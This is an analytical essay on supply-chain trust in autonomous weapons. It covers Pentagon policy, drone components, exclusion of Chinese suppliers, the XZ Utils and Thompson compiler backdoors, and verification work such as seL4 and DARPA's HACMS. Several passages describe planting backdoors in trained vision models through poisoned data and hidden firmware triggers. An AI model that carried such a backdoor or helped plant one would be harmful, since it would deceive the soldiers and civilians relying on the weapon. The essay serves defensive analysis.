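# Supply-chain and contractor trust in autonomous weapons and military AI

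## What an autonomous weapon is made of and whom its user has to trust

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces usually buy such weapons rather than build them. The seller is a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract, which buys chips, cameras, software and trained AI models from subcontractors who have suppliers of their own. Armed forces get other military AI, such as programs that sort intelligence or suggest targets, in much the same way. Supply-chain and contractor trust is the problem of how far an armed force can rely on products it did not make and often cannot fully inspect, and on the companies that service them after the sale. One risk is a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with a product or one of its components before it reaches the user. A supplier can also fail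 its customer without tampering with anything, for example by going out of business or keeping a password.

### The Pentagon's definition

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. It covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by its operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that governments have no agreed definition for use in international talks. Most writers start from the directive's definition, according to Wyatt (2023) in *Examining Supply Chain Risks in Autonomous Weapon Systems and Artificial Intelligence*. The category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which attack without waiting for that person's consent. A semi-autonomous weapon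 attacks only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has chosen.

The version of the directive in force appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), dated 25 January 2023, which replaced a 2012 version. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version had been made public by early December.

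The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human to approve every attack, though people sometimes think it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, discussed the 2012 version and noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The policy section of the 2023 version doesn't require human approval of every attack either. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and for a senior review of most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. Yet *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news outlet NOTUS, quotes a Pentagon official who cited the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The official may have meant actual practice, but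 the text does not guarantee it. Because semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review, how a weapon is labeled also affects who reviews it before it is fielded.

### One drone, part by part

A soldier launches a small strike drone, a quadcopter with an explosive charge, towards a road behind enemy lines, and jamming breaks the radio link on the way. In the last seconds of flight, a vision model, a program trained on labelled pictures to recognise military trucks, picks one of the vehicles in front of the camera and steers the drone into it. The drone is an autonomous weapon because it chose the target itself. If the soldier had marked that truck on a screen before the link broke, the same drone would have counted as semi-autonomous.

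Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons both exist. Ukraine gets the Bumblebee drone from companies led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. A human must select its target, but it can then finish the attack alone, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Russia's V2U reportedly selects targets too, though that account, in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, rests partly on Ukrainian intelligence. A single product may be able to operate either way. Altius drones, from the American firm Anduril, could plausibly fly a whole mission unaided, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. If only design choices and operating procedure keep such a drone semi-autonomous, someone who can alter its software may be able to make it autonomous.

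The company that sells the drone makes few of its parts. The table shows who typically makes each part and what that maker could do to the user. A spy on the maker's staff or an intruder in its computers can do the same things, even if the maker is honest.

| Part | Typical maker | What a dishonest or compromised maker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe and motors | Commercial drone-parts firms, many of them Chinese | Ship parts that wear out early, or stop shipping |
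| Flight controller and autopilot software | Electronics firms for the board; the prime contractor or open-source projects such as ArduPilot and PX4 for the software | Hide a function that makes the drone crash or ignore commands under some condition |
| Camera | Makers of sensors for phones, cars and security cameras | Degrade or alter the picture that reaches the vision model |
| Satellite-navigation receiver | Specialist chip firms | Report a false position in certain places or on certain dates |
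| Radio | Commercial or military radio firms | Reveal where the operator is, or accept a stranger's commands |
| Computing module | Firms such as Raspberry Pi and Nvidia, with chips from contract factories in East Asia | Build a hidden fault into the chip, or withhold supply |
| Trained vision model | The prime contractor or a software firm, often starting from a public model | Train it to overlook, or to attack, anything that bears a certain mark |
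| Ground software | The prime contractor, a subcontractor or an open-source project | Show the operator a false picture, or copy the mission plans |
| Update service | The prime contractor or software supplier, often on rented servers | Send a harmful update, or refuse a needed one |
| Warhead and fuze | Munitions companies and state arsenals | Supply duds, or fuzes that fire too early |

A bench test will usually reveal a weak motor, and the buyer can get another one elsewhere. The parts that carry software are harder to judge. Firmware, the stored software that runs a device's basic functions, is in the camera, the receiver and the radio as well as the flight controller. A hidden function in any of them can stay inactive through every test until a particular date, place or signal triggers it. Many of these devices began as civilian products. AI supply chains cross several jurisdictions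 and mix civilian with military firms, and Wyatt argues that this makes it harder to hold anyone to account. The soldier who launches the drone is trusting a volunteer who once contributed to the autopilot and whoever labelled the pictures of trucks, and the prime contractor may not know either of their names.

### Four ways for trust to fail

Some of the failures in the table involve malice, while in others a delivery just stops. The failures fall into four kinds, which need different remedies: a hidden function, a cut-off of parts or support, control that the supplier keeps after delivery, and honest error that nobody checked.

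A hidden function is one that somebody deliberately put in a product without the buyer's knowledge. Engineers call it a backdoor if it gives someone access or changes how the system behaves on a secret signal, and a hardware trojan if it sits in a chip or circuit. Its obvious use is to make the weapon miss. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned that an adversary might instead manipulate hastily fielded systems so that they hit friendly troops or local civilians, because the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in the host country after one such incident. He cited no case of this and asked whether the Pentagon had studied it. The worry is therefore speculative, but the logic seems sound.

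A supplier, or the government that rules over it, can openly cut off parts, repairs or updates. Wyatt relays a warning from Fedasiuk and colleagues that an adversary could hamper Western access to advanced chips, and adds that Taiwan, the main source of them, is vulnerable to China. An army could still use the drones it had in stock, but it would struggle to replace them once they ran out, which happens quickly with weapons that destroy themselves on impact.

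A supplier keeps control of a product after delivery when it can still reach it, perhaps through an update channel, a licence check or an account on its servers. The extreme case is a kill switch, meaning any way to disable a delivered system remotely. According to LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), NSPM-11 requires agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. Supplier access also creates a risk from adversaries, because anyone who steals the supplier's credentials can use the same channel.

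Of the four, honest error that nobody checked is quite possibly the most common. For example, a developer trains a vision model on summer pictures, nobody tests it on snow, and the army then fights in snow. Some evidence suggests that such checks are missed. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, when "don't know" may be a reasonable answer. The capacity to check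 could also shrink, because the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut two-thirds from the office that oversees operational testing, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Protecting against one kind of failure can make another more likely. An update channel lets the maker correct the snow problem in days, but an attacker could use the same channel to disable the fleet. A second supplier of computing modules protects against a supply cut-off but adds another factory where someone could tamper with them.

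### Why autonomy raises the stakes

A piloted aircraft also runs on bought chips and software, but autonomy removes some of the safeguards that could keep a fault from causing harm, starting with the crew. Wyatt argues that once no human handles the critical functions, safe operation depends entirely on manufactured components. In one of his examples, a person using a rifle with a badly adjusted scope can recognise the error and correct for it. In the last seconds of an autonomous drone's attack, nobody is in a position to see that the truck it has targeted is an ambulance.

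Unlike pilots, who make different mistakes from one another, drones that carry the same model weights will tend to make the same mistake whenever they meet the same conditions. Weights are the numbers that come out of training and determine how an AI model behaves. After a crash, an air force can ground the remaining aircraft and look for the cause. But if it has launched two hundred drones together, most of them may have met the conditions that caused the crash before anyone has examined the first wreck.

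The operator also can't count on calling the drones back. Armies want targeting on board largely because jamming cuts radio links. Just Security reports that the drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, could adjust their flight paths after losing the pilot's signal. A drone that can attack without a link can also attack without receiving an order to stop. The directive sets requirements for ending an attack and resisting tampering, but a safeguard that runs in the drone's software is no more trustworthy than that software.

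A programmer can read ordinary software and could find an instruction to misbehave on a certain date, but nobody can read a vision model that way. It consists of millions of weights, and no single weight stands for "truck". The model learns its behaviour from training pictures, so an attacker can change how the weapon behaves by planting misleading examples among them, a method called data poisoning, without touching the weapon's code. Wyatt cites Morgan and colleagues for the point that isolating a system from every network makes it more resilient to hacking but still leaves it open to poisoned data. How well testers can find a backdoor planted this way before the weapon is used is an empirical question.

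Autonomy removes one dependence, because a drone that carries its own model can attack without a supplier's server. Nobody can stop it by switching a server off. Much of the AI that armed forces now argue about with their suppliers lacks that advantage because it runs only in data centres.

### AI in the weapon and AI in the planning room

People who argue publicly about AI weapons often confuse two kinds of model. The model in a drone is small and only judges whether a shape in the picture is a target. Drones in Ukraine often run such models on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, according to Transformer. Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on far bigger machines, and military staffs use them to sift intelligence and help find likely targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found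 no public sign that the Pentagon uses Claude, or any of the other most advanced general-purpose models, inside an autonomous weapon.

NOTUS reported that Claude helped to plan and coordinate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Early in that war the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The report does not establish that a language model chose the school. If outdated data was the cause, the fault was in a record rather than a weapon, and a drone that worked perfectly would still have hit the school.

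Where to draw the line around an autonomous weapon became a commercial question early in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI then signed an agreement with the Pentagon and pledged that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons. It argued that its models would run only in the cloud, whereas a weapon that decides for itself in real time must carry its model on board. Transformer, citing a report in The Atlantic, notes that Anthropic rejected this reasoning. The report described the distinction as "less a wall and more of a gradient", since networks now connect battlefield drones to data centres. For the drone on the road, OpenAI is right about the last seconds of flight, but a language model may well have proposed that road as the place to send it.

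Directive 3000.09 follows the narrower view. It governs weapon systems but not other autonomous systems, which seems to exclude most planning software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that links the steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would go part of the way by having the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, which an analyst in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change".

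The two kinds of AI also expose their user to different failures. The army has its own copy of the drone's vision model, including any faults or hidden functions, and the supplier cannot access it after delivery if the drone has no update channel. A language model usually stays on servers that the supplier or a cloud company runs. Depending on the contract and the network, the supplier may be able to change the model, restrict what it will do, or withdraw it during a war.

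## The view that suppliers tied to rival states must be kept out

The drone that the soldier launched towards the road probably had Chinese motors and may well have had a Chinese camera. Many officials in Washington and New Delhi think that no weapon should contain parts from a maker that has to obey a rival government, even if no one has ever caught that maker doing something wrong.

### The case for exclusion

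The clearest official statement of this view is a national security determination on foreign drones from December 2025. Agencies convened by the White House wrote it for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment in the United States, and the FCC published it in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025). The agencies argue that some countries' laws can compel a company to pass on live flight data and pictures, or to change a drone's behaviour through a software update. They say the United States therefore has "no assurance" that those countries will not hold back updates, tamper with particular devices or "subtly degrade" their performance.

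People who hold this view usually cite Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A 2021 regulation also requires companies in China to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, so the ministry may learn of a flaw in a flight controller before a foreign army that uses it does.

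Inspection doesn't remove the worry, because it covers only the units examined, and the supplier will go on making new units and writing software updates. Subtle degradation would be especially hard to prove, since a battery that fades a little early looks like any other cheap battery. In 2021, a Pentagon analysis found no malicious code in two models that DJI, the Chinese firm that is the world's largest drone maker, had built for government customers. The Pentagon called the release of that finding unauthorised and repeated that DJI's products posed a potential threat. Its position makes sense if it was worried about what Beijing could order DJI to do later, but not if it was worried only about the code in those two models.

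Even if a part is harmless, its supply can be cut off. The evidence for this risk is much stronger than the evidence for hidden functions, because cut-offs have already happened. For hidden functions, the determination cites only legal powers and technical possibilities, and no drone in which anyone found one.

### What the United States has banned

Congress set most of the American rules in its yearly defence authorisation acts, and lawyers refer to the bans by section number. The FCC added its own restrictions under telecommunications law.

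| Measure | What it stops | Main exceptions | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 848 of the 2020 act | The Pentagon buying or flying drones from China and, since a later amendment, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or drones with flight controllers, radios, cameras or operating software from there | Testing, intelligence and counter-drone work; waivers | In force |
| American Security Drone Act, part of the 2024 act | Federal agencies and contractors buying or flying drones that a listed foreign entity made or assembled; since December 2025, spending federal funds on them | Exemptions and waivers | In force until 22 December 2028 |
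| Section 889 of the 2019 act | Agencies buying Huawei or ZTE telecoms equipment and some Chinese surveillance cameras, or hiring companies that use them | Roaming and interconnection; equipment that cannot read or route user data; waivers | In force |
| Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" | Pentagon contracts with listed firms, DJI among them | Waivers | In force; a ban on buying through third parties starts in 2027 |
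| FCC Covered List | New models of foreign-made drones and critical components getting the approval they need for sale | Approved drones, mostly American drones, conditional approvals, toys | In force; a wider sales ban is at the proposal stage |
| Section 1532 of the 2026 act | The Pentagon and its contractors using AI from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, its backer High-Flyer and some other developers tied to rival states | Waivers, for instance for research and testing | In force |

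Section 848 matters most for a strike drone. It covers parts that handle data or commands, but not motors, batteries or airframes. The Pentagon keeps a list of vetted drones, called Blue UAS (for "unmanned aircraft systems"), and a companion list of compliant components and software, so that each buyer doesn't have to trace parts.

The American Security Drone Act extended a similar ban to the rest of the government. An interim rule by DoD, GSA, and NASA (2024), the agencies that write the federal purchasing rules, added the ban to new contracts from 12 November 2024. It will lapse in 2028 unless Congress renews it, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. Section 889 is harsher in one respect, because a company that uses Huawei equipment anywhere in its business can lose its federal contracts, even if the equipment is unrelated to the contracted work.

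The Pentagon put DJI on the 1260H list in October 2022, and DJI sued two years later. In August 2026 an appeals court sent the case back to a lower court, according to Godoy and Freifeld's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (2026). The judges found "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, and held that the lower court should not have relied on the unclassified record alone. DJI says it is not a military company and condemns the use of its products in combat, according to Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026). The ruling leaves DJI on the list for now. It also shows how awkward exclusion can be when the supplier and the public may never see the evidence for it.

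The FCC's action reaches furthest because it covers the civilian market. Nearly every device that transmits needs the agency's authorisation before anyone can sell it in the United States. Until late 2025 the Covered List dealt with particular high-risk suppliers. On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components, including batteries and motors. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) discusses this shift from suppliers to whole product categories. The rule names no country, but *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the list as widely understood to target China.

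Because the ban was so broad, the FCC began adding exceptions within about two weeks. It exempted Blue UAS drones and those that meet the "Buy American" standard, which requires assembly in the United States and at least 65% American components by value. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) extended both exceptions to 1 January 2028. Other makers can ask the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval. Rupprecht Law, a drone lawyer's site, explains that these makers must present a plan to move production of all critical components to the United States, even components that need no FCC authorisation. The approval now lasts as long as the maker keeps to its plan and passes updated vetting.

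Owners may keep flying the drones they have, and shops may still sell older models, but the FCC has proposed ending some of those sales. According to the FCC's July fact sheet (2026), the ban would cover foreign "military-grade" drones, a category that might include anything with a thermal camera, a laser scanner, a docking station or the ability to fly in a swarm. The law firm Akin Gump notes that a parallel proposal singles out DJI's equipment. Comments on both proposals closed by early September, and *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026) still described the first as a proposal on 1 December.

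The military-grade ban would exempt sales to the federal government, so it would not itself keep Chinese parts out of American weapons. The armed forces would benefit indirectly if civilian sales let American makers grow large enough to supply a war. The December determination states this aim, referring to "both peacetime and wartime demand".

The 2026 act applied the same thinking to AI models, but only part of the argument applies to them. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, and Beijing cannot withdraw a downloaded copy, so the main remaining fear is hidden behaviour. Further limits may follow, since AI and supply chains were among the main China items in both chambers' plans for 2027, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*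 (2026) was still a bill in early December, with a print date of 8 December.

The Pentagon also has separate powers over "supply-chain risk", which it used in 2026 against Anthropic, an American company.

### How much comes from China

In 2024, China made about 94% of the world's sintered permanent magnets, the strong kind used in electric motors, according to the International Energy Agency. The agency also puts China's share of battery production at more than three-quarters. Trade statistics don't separate drone motors and cameras from other motors and cameras, so China's shares of those markets are less certain. But many of the best-known brands are Chinese, including T-Motor and iFlight for motors and Caddx, RunCam and Foxeer for the small cameras on attack drones. DJI's finished drones make up over half of the American commercial drone market, according to Xinhua.

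These dependences are nested. A factory in Kyiv or Ohio can wind its own motors and still need Chinese magnets to put in them.

Ukraine has probably tried harder than any other country to replace Chinese parts while fighting a war. In March 2025 the Ukrainian firm Vyriy delivered 1,000 small attack drones that it described as made entirely from Ukrainian components, but the defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million drones of that type that year. Ukrainian companies now make frames, flight controllers, radios, motors and some thermal cameras. Magnets and battery cells are harder to make because they require a chemical and metals industry. President Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped selling DJI's Mavic drones to Ukraine while still selling them to Russia. Beijing denied this. Ukraine has kept buying Chinese parts because it would otherwise have far fewer drones.

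### Skydio's batteries and India's cancelled orders

Skydio, a Californian company, makes reconnaissance drones for the US Army and has sent many to Ukraine. In October 2024 China sanctioned it, officially in response to American arms sales to Taiwan, and Chinese authorities told its battery supplier to stop deliveries. Skydio had no other supplier ready. It told customers it would ration batteries to one per drone and did not expect new sources until the following spring.

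The episode is the best evidence for the exclusion view, since a rival government cut off an American weapons supplier's batteries within weeks. It is also evidence against the American rules of the time. Skydio's drones could be on the Blue UAS list because Section 848 does not cover batteries, so the list gave buyers no protection against this cut-off. The FCC's list of critical components does include batteries, but generic batteries that never needed FCC authorisation still don't need it, according to the trade site DroneLife's report of the agency's guidance. The relocation plans that makers must file to get a conditional approval probably put more useful pressure on them.

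Enforcing a ban on a rival's parts requires tracing them, which proved difficult in India. India shares a disputed border with China, and in 2023 it told bidders for military drones that it would not accept parts from neighbouring countries on security grounds. Chinese parts still got into the bids, and in February 2025 the defence ministry cancelled contracts for 400 logistics drones, worth about 2.3 billion rupees (some $27 million), because they contained Chinese components. Officials feared that an adversary could take control of the drones or extract data from them, though they published no proof of a hidden function. The cancellation left the army without drones it had wanted for carrying supplies, largely along the border with China.

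### What the country of origin leaves out

One objection is that a product's country of origin is a poor guide to what is inside it. The Buy American standard counts the cost of components, and a flight controller may account for a small part of a drone's price even though it controls where the drone flies. A drone could therefore pass the 65% test with a foreign flight controller. If the controller were Chinese, Section 848 would stop the Pentagon from buying the drone, but the FCC's 65% test alone would not exclude it.

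The rule also errs by restricting makers from countries that are not rivals of the United States. By July 2026, those that had needed conditional approvals included Verity, a Swiss firm whose drones count stock inside warehouses, and companies from Austria and Hungary. A brand from a friendly country also doesn't guarantee that a product can be trusted. The pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024 carried a Taiwanese brand.

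Supporters of exclusion can accept most of this, since they never claimed that American parts are free of faults or spies. They argue that an American court can order an American company to open its records and can jail an employee who tampers with a product, but can't protect a Chinese engineer who refuses an order from Beijing. I don't think the objection defeats that argument, but it does limit it. The argument supports keeping out suppliers that answer to a hostile government, and gives much less reason to keep out Swiss suppliers.

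Enforcing even the narrower rule requires knowing who made each part, and the parts that matter may come from suppliers three or four tiers down. In October 2026 the FCC barred two products that contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, under a new rule against "logic-bearing components" from companies on its list. The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* notes that there is no central list of all the companies whose components trigger the ban. A manufacturer has to work out for itself whether a chip's maker belongs to a listed group.

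Some sellers may also lie. In July 2026 the FCC moved to revoke two authorisations it had granted to Odyssey Robot, a company it accuses of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States. It was the agency's first such case against a drone company. The case seems to me a sign both that enforcement works and that the system had been relying on the seller's word. Penalties for false claims will at least make honest tracing more attractive to the next applicant.

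### Who governs open-source software

Excluding suppliers by country works least well for open-source software, which volunteers and company engineers in many countries write in public and anyone may copy. Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes how pictures from a drone's camera may pass through OpenCV, a free library for analysing images, and then through machine-learning frameworks that depend on hundreds of other packages. Developers use this kind of software for target recognition and drone guidance in Ukraine. OpenCV would be hard to assign to one country, because it began at Intel, an American company, and engineers at Intel's offices in Russia were among its main early contributors.

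It is more useful to know who governs a package. Its maintainers decide which changes go in, and whoever controls the repository, the website that holds the code, controls what everyone else downloads. Just Security discusses two cases that support different conclusions. The first is easyjson, a widely used package for handling data. It drew scrutiny in 2025 because its maintainers had ties to VK, a Russian technology company whose chief executive is under US sanctions, but nobody found malicious code in it.

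The second is XZ Utils, a compression tool that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor spent about three years earning trust within the project, became a maintainer and then planted a backdoor. Automated security tools missed it. An engineer found it in 2024 only because he noticed that a computer was using more processing power than it should. The contributor used a name that nobody has publicly matched to a real person, so a ban by nationality could not have been applied to them.

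In October 2024 the Linux developers tried exclusion by country, removing about a dozen Russians from the list of maintainers and citing compliance requirements. The Russians' code stayed in, because taking it out would have broken things for users everywhere. This probably shows the practical limit of such exclusion for software, which is that a project can stop future contributions from a country but can't easily undo past ones.

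Just Security proposes a more targeted remedy. The Pentagon offices that run weapons programmes would identify their most critical systems and review who controls the software in them, with help from the contractor's security staff and from counterintelligence. They would check who maintains the software, who controls the repository, and whether a foreign government has influence over the maintainers or the repository. They would start from a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software, but it would not answer these questions by itself, because XZ Utils would have appeared on such a list as an ordinary component.

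Such a review would very likely have flagged easyjson. I am less sure about XZ Utils, because the attacker had no known employer or country. An alert reviewer might still have worried that a newcomer was taking over an important package from a single overworked maintainer. That kind of review would examine how the project runs and treat nationality as only one clue among several.

### Cost and delay

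Exclusion is expensive, at least at first. The US Interior Department grounded its largely Chinese-made drone fleet in 2020. According to an internal memo from 2021, obtained by the Financial Times, the approved replacements cost eight to 14 times as much as the drones the department had been using. Prices have probably changed since then, as more companies have entered the market. Quality can also suffer. In 2024 Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, conceded that an earlier model had not been very successful at the front in Ukraine. Russian jamming defeated many American drones there, and soldiers often preferred cheap Chinese ones.

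The restrictions also affect civilian users. Timm objects that thermal cameras, one of the features that would make a drone "military-grade", are among the best tools search-and-rescue teams have. The law firm Pillsbury calls the proposed definition "extremely broad" and expects it to catch purely commercial devices. Business groups that otherwise like the FCC's deregulation have complained about its import limits, according to Law360's *FCC Nat'l Security Clampdown Draws Rare Industry Rebukes*.

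Supporters of a ban usually reply that the low price of Chinese parts leaves out the risk of losing them in a war. They argue that a ban causes the shortage in peacetime, when factories have time to respond, instead of letting Beijing choose the timing. The FCC claims that over $4 billion has gone to drone and related production companies in the United States since its December 2025 decision. That may be true, but we can't tell how much the ban added, because the Pentagon was also planning to buy many more drones in that period, and investors would have noticed that too.

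I find the reply persuasive for a country at peace but much weaker for one at war. Ukraine could not stop fighting for two years while it built a magnet industry. Even a country with time could replace parts in stages. It could exclude Chinese flight controllers and radios immediately, because those can carry a hidden function, and keep buying simple motors and airframes while it builds up stocks and finds other suppliers. Section 848 already makes roughly this distinction. The stocks are essential, though, because China cut off Skydio's supply of batteries, which Section 848 permitted.

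## The view that every part should be checked or contained, whoever made it

People who think that banning rivals' parts misses the main problem often start with Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, given when he received computing's highest prize. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a backdoor that nobody could find by reading the source code that programmers write. He was an American at Bell Labs who had helped create Unix, the operating system he subverted, so no rule about country of origin would have kept him out.

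Many people who hold this view work for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or receive its funding. They want an armed force to trust a product based on what it can verify about the product itself, because even a friendly supplier can be infiltrated or careless. In 2020, investigators found that intruders had put a backdoor into updates from SolarWinds, a Texas software company. SolarWinds had unwittingly sent the backdoor to thousands of customers, including US government agencies. If the buyer can't check a part, the rest of the system should contain it so that it can do little harm if it's bad.

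### A backdoor with no trace in the source

A program called a compiler translates source code into an executable, the file of instructions that the computer runs. Executables are very hard to read, so reviewers usually read the source and assume that the compiler translated it faithfully. Thompson's attack exploited that assumption in four steps.

1. He altered the compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and translated it into a version that accepted a secret password as well as the user's own.
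2. The login source was still clean, but anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen the trick. He therefore added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this doctored source once and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both alterations from the source.

From then on, anyone who compiled the clean compiler source got another doctored compiler, and anyone who compiled the clean login source got a login program with the backdoor.

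A compiler can pass on something its source doesn't contain, as a harmless example from Thompson shows. To teach a compiler that the symbol "\v" stands for the vertical tab character, a programmer has to write that character's number, 11, into the source once. After compiling and installing that version, the programmer can replace the 11 with "\v", because the installed compiler already translates "\v" to 11. The source no longer contains the number, but each later compiler gets it from the one before.

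Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", a rule no army could follow. The summary under his title suggested that it might be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. This suggestion is closer to the case for exclusion than to the case for checking, so anyone who prefers checking needs an answer to the attack Thompson described.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, described a test for Thompson's trick that requires a second compiler from somebody else. Suppose the suspect compiler is A, which its makers say they built by running A on its own source, and the second compiler is T. The tester first compiles A's source with T. The result, A1, will differ from A in its instructions because T translates code differently, but it should behave as A's source prescribes. The tester then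 compiles A's source again, using A1. If A has not been tampered with, A and A1 translate in exactly the same way, so the new file should match A bit for bit. If A carries Thompson's trick, it contains instructions that nothing in this process would have added, and the files will differ.

T may be slow and may even have backdoors, as long as none of them is triggered by A's source. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which is very widely used in industry, and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source.

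### Repeatable builds and lists of components

Reproducible builds apply the same idea of comparison to ordinary programs. Several parties compile the same source on separate machines and check that they get identical files. If an intruder had altered the supplier's build computer, as at SolarWinds, the supplier's file would not match the others. The check works only if outsiders can get the source, which commercial suppliers often refuse to share, and if the build leaves out details that vary, such as the time of day. It would not have been enough against the XZ Utils backdoor, because the attacker had put the malicious material into the package that everyone built from, so the matching files would all have contained it.

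A software bill of materials only names components, so it would not have exposed that backdoor either. It helps once someone has discovered a flaw in a library, because an army with good lists can look up which of its drones contain that library. Without such lists, the army has to ask each prime contractor, who may have to ask subcontractors.

### What a proof can establish

Testing can't rule out hidden behaviour, because nobody can try every input. Kathleen Fisher, who then headed DARPA's software office, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* that testing "can never tell you what the system will never do". Formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software, can sometimes establish this. Engineers write a specification, such as that no command without a valid signature ever reaches the motors.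 They then write a proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input, and a computer checks each step.

The guarantees vary in strength. A fairly weak one is memory safety, which blocks a large family of attacks by ensuring that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. The strongest is functional correctness, a proof that the code does everything its specification requires.

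The best-known example of functional correctness is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and communicate with which others. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Its makers spent two person-years designing and writing it, and 11 more proving it correct. They also proved that the executable matches the source code. This is a second answer to Thompson, because the proof covers the compiler's output and the user no longer has to trust the compiler.

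seL4 matters here mainly because it can divide a computer into partitions and guarantee that a program in one partition affects the others only through channels the designer has allowed. A buyer can then put a camera program of doubtful origin in one partition and flight control in another, without having to prove anything about the camera program.

### HACMS

DARPA tested this combination of proof and separation in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Its air team worked on a hobbyist's quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA hired professional attackers and gave them six weeks with the documents and source code.

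Before any changes, the attackers easily took control of both aircraft. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves. Boeing's engineers had been confident that their helicopter was immune, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025). Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the attackers took it over within an hour, through faults involving third-party components. This is good evidence that friendly suppliers can be careless.

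In the first phase the researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, and proved that it was memory-safe, that it would discard any message that was malformed or not properly authenticated, and that any valid message that reached the aircraft would eventually take effect at the motors. The proof couldn't guarantee that a message would get through jamming. The attackers again had six weeks and all the source code, but they could only attack by radio and failed to get in.

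In the second, harder phase, the researchers installed seL4 on the mission computers of both aircraft and put unverified camera software, running on Linux, in a separate partition. They then gave the attackers full administrator rights inside that partition, as if a supplier had delivered a malicious camera program. The attackers could destroy the camera software, and did so on the quadcopter in flight, but in six weeks they never got out of the partition or disturbed the flight of either aircraft. DARPA says it repeated the attack on the helicopter with two pilots aboard, and they noticed nothing.

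The last phase included a simulated supply-chain attack. Malicious code in the helicopter's camera software tried to reroute the aircraft into forbidden airspace. In another test, a doctored maintenance device plugged into a USB socket tried to spread a virus. The final software stopped both attacks. It included a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands when the aircraft is about to leave a set area.

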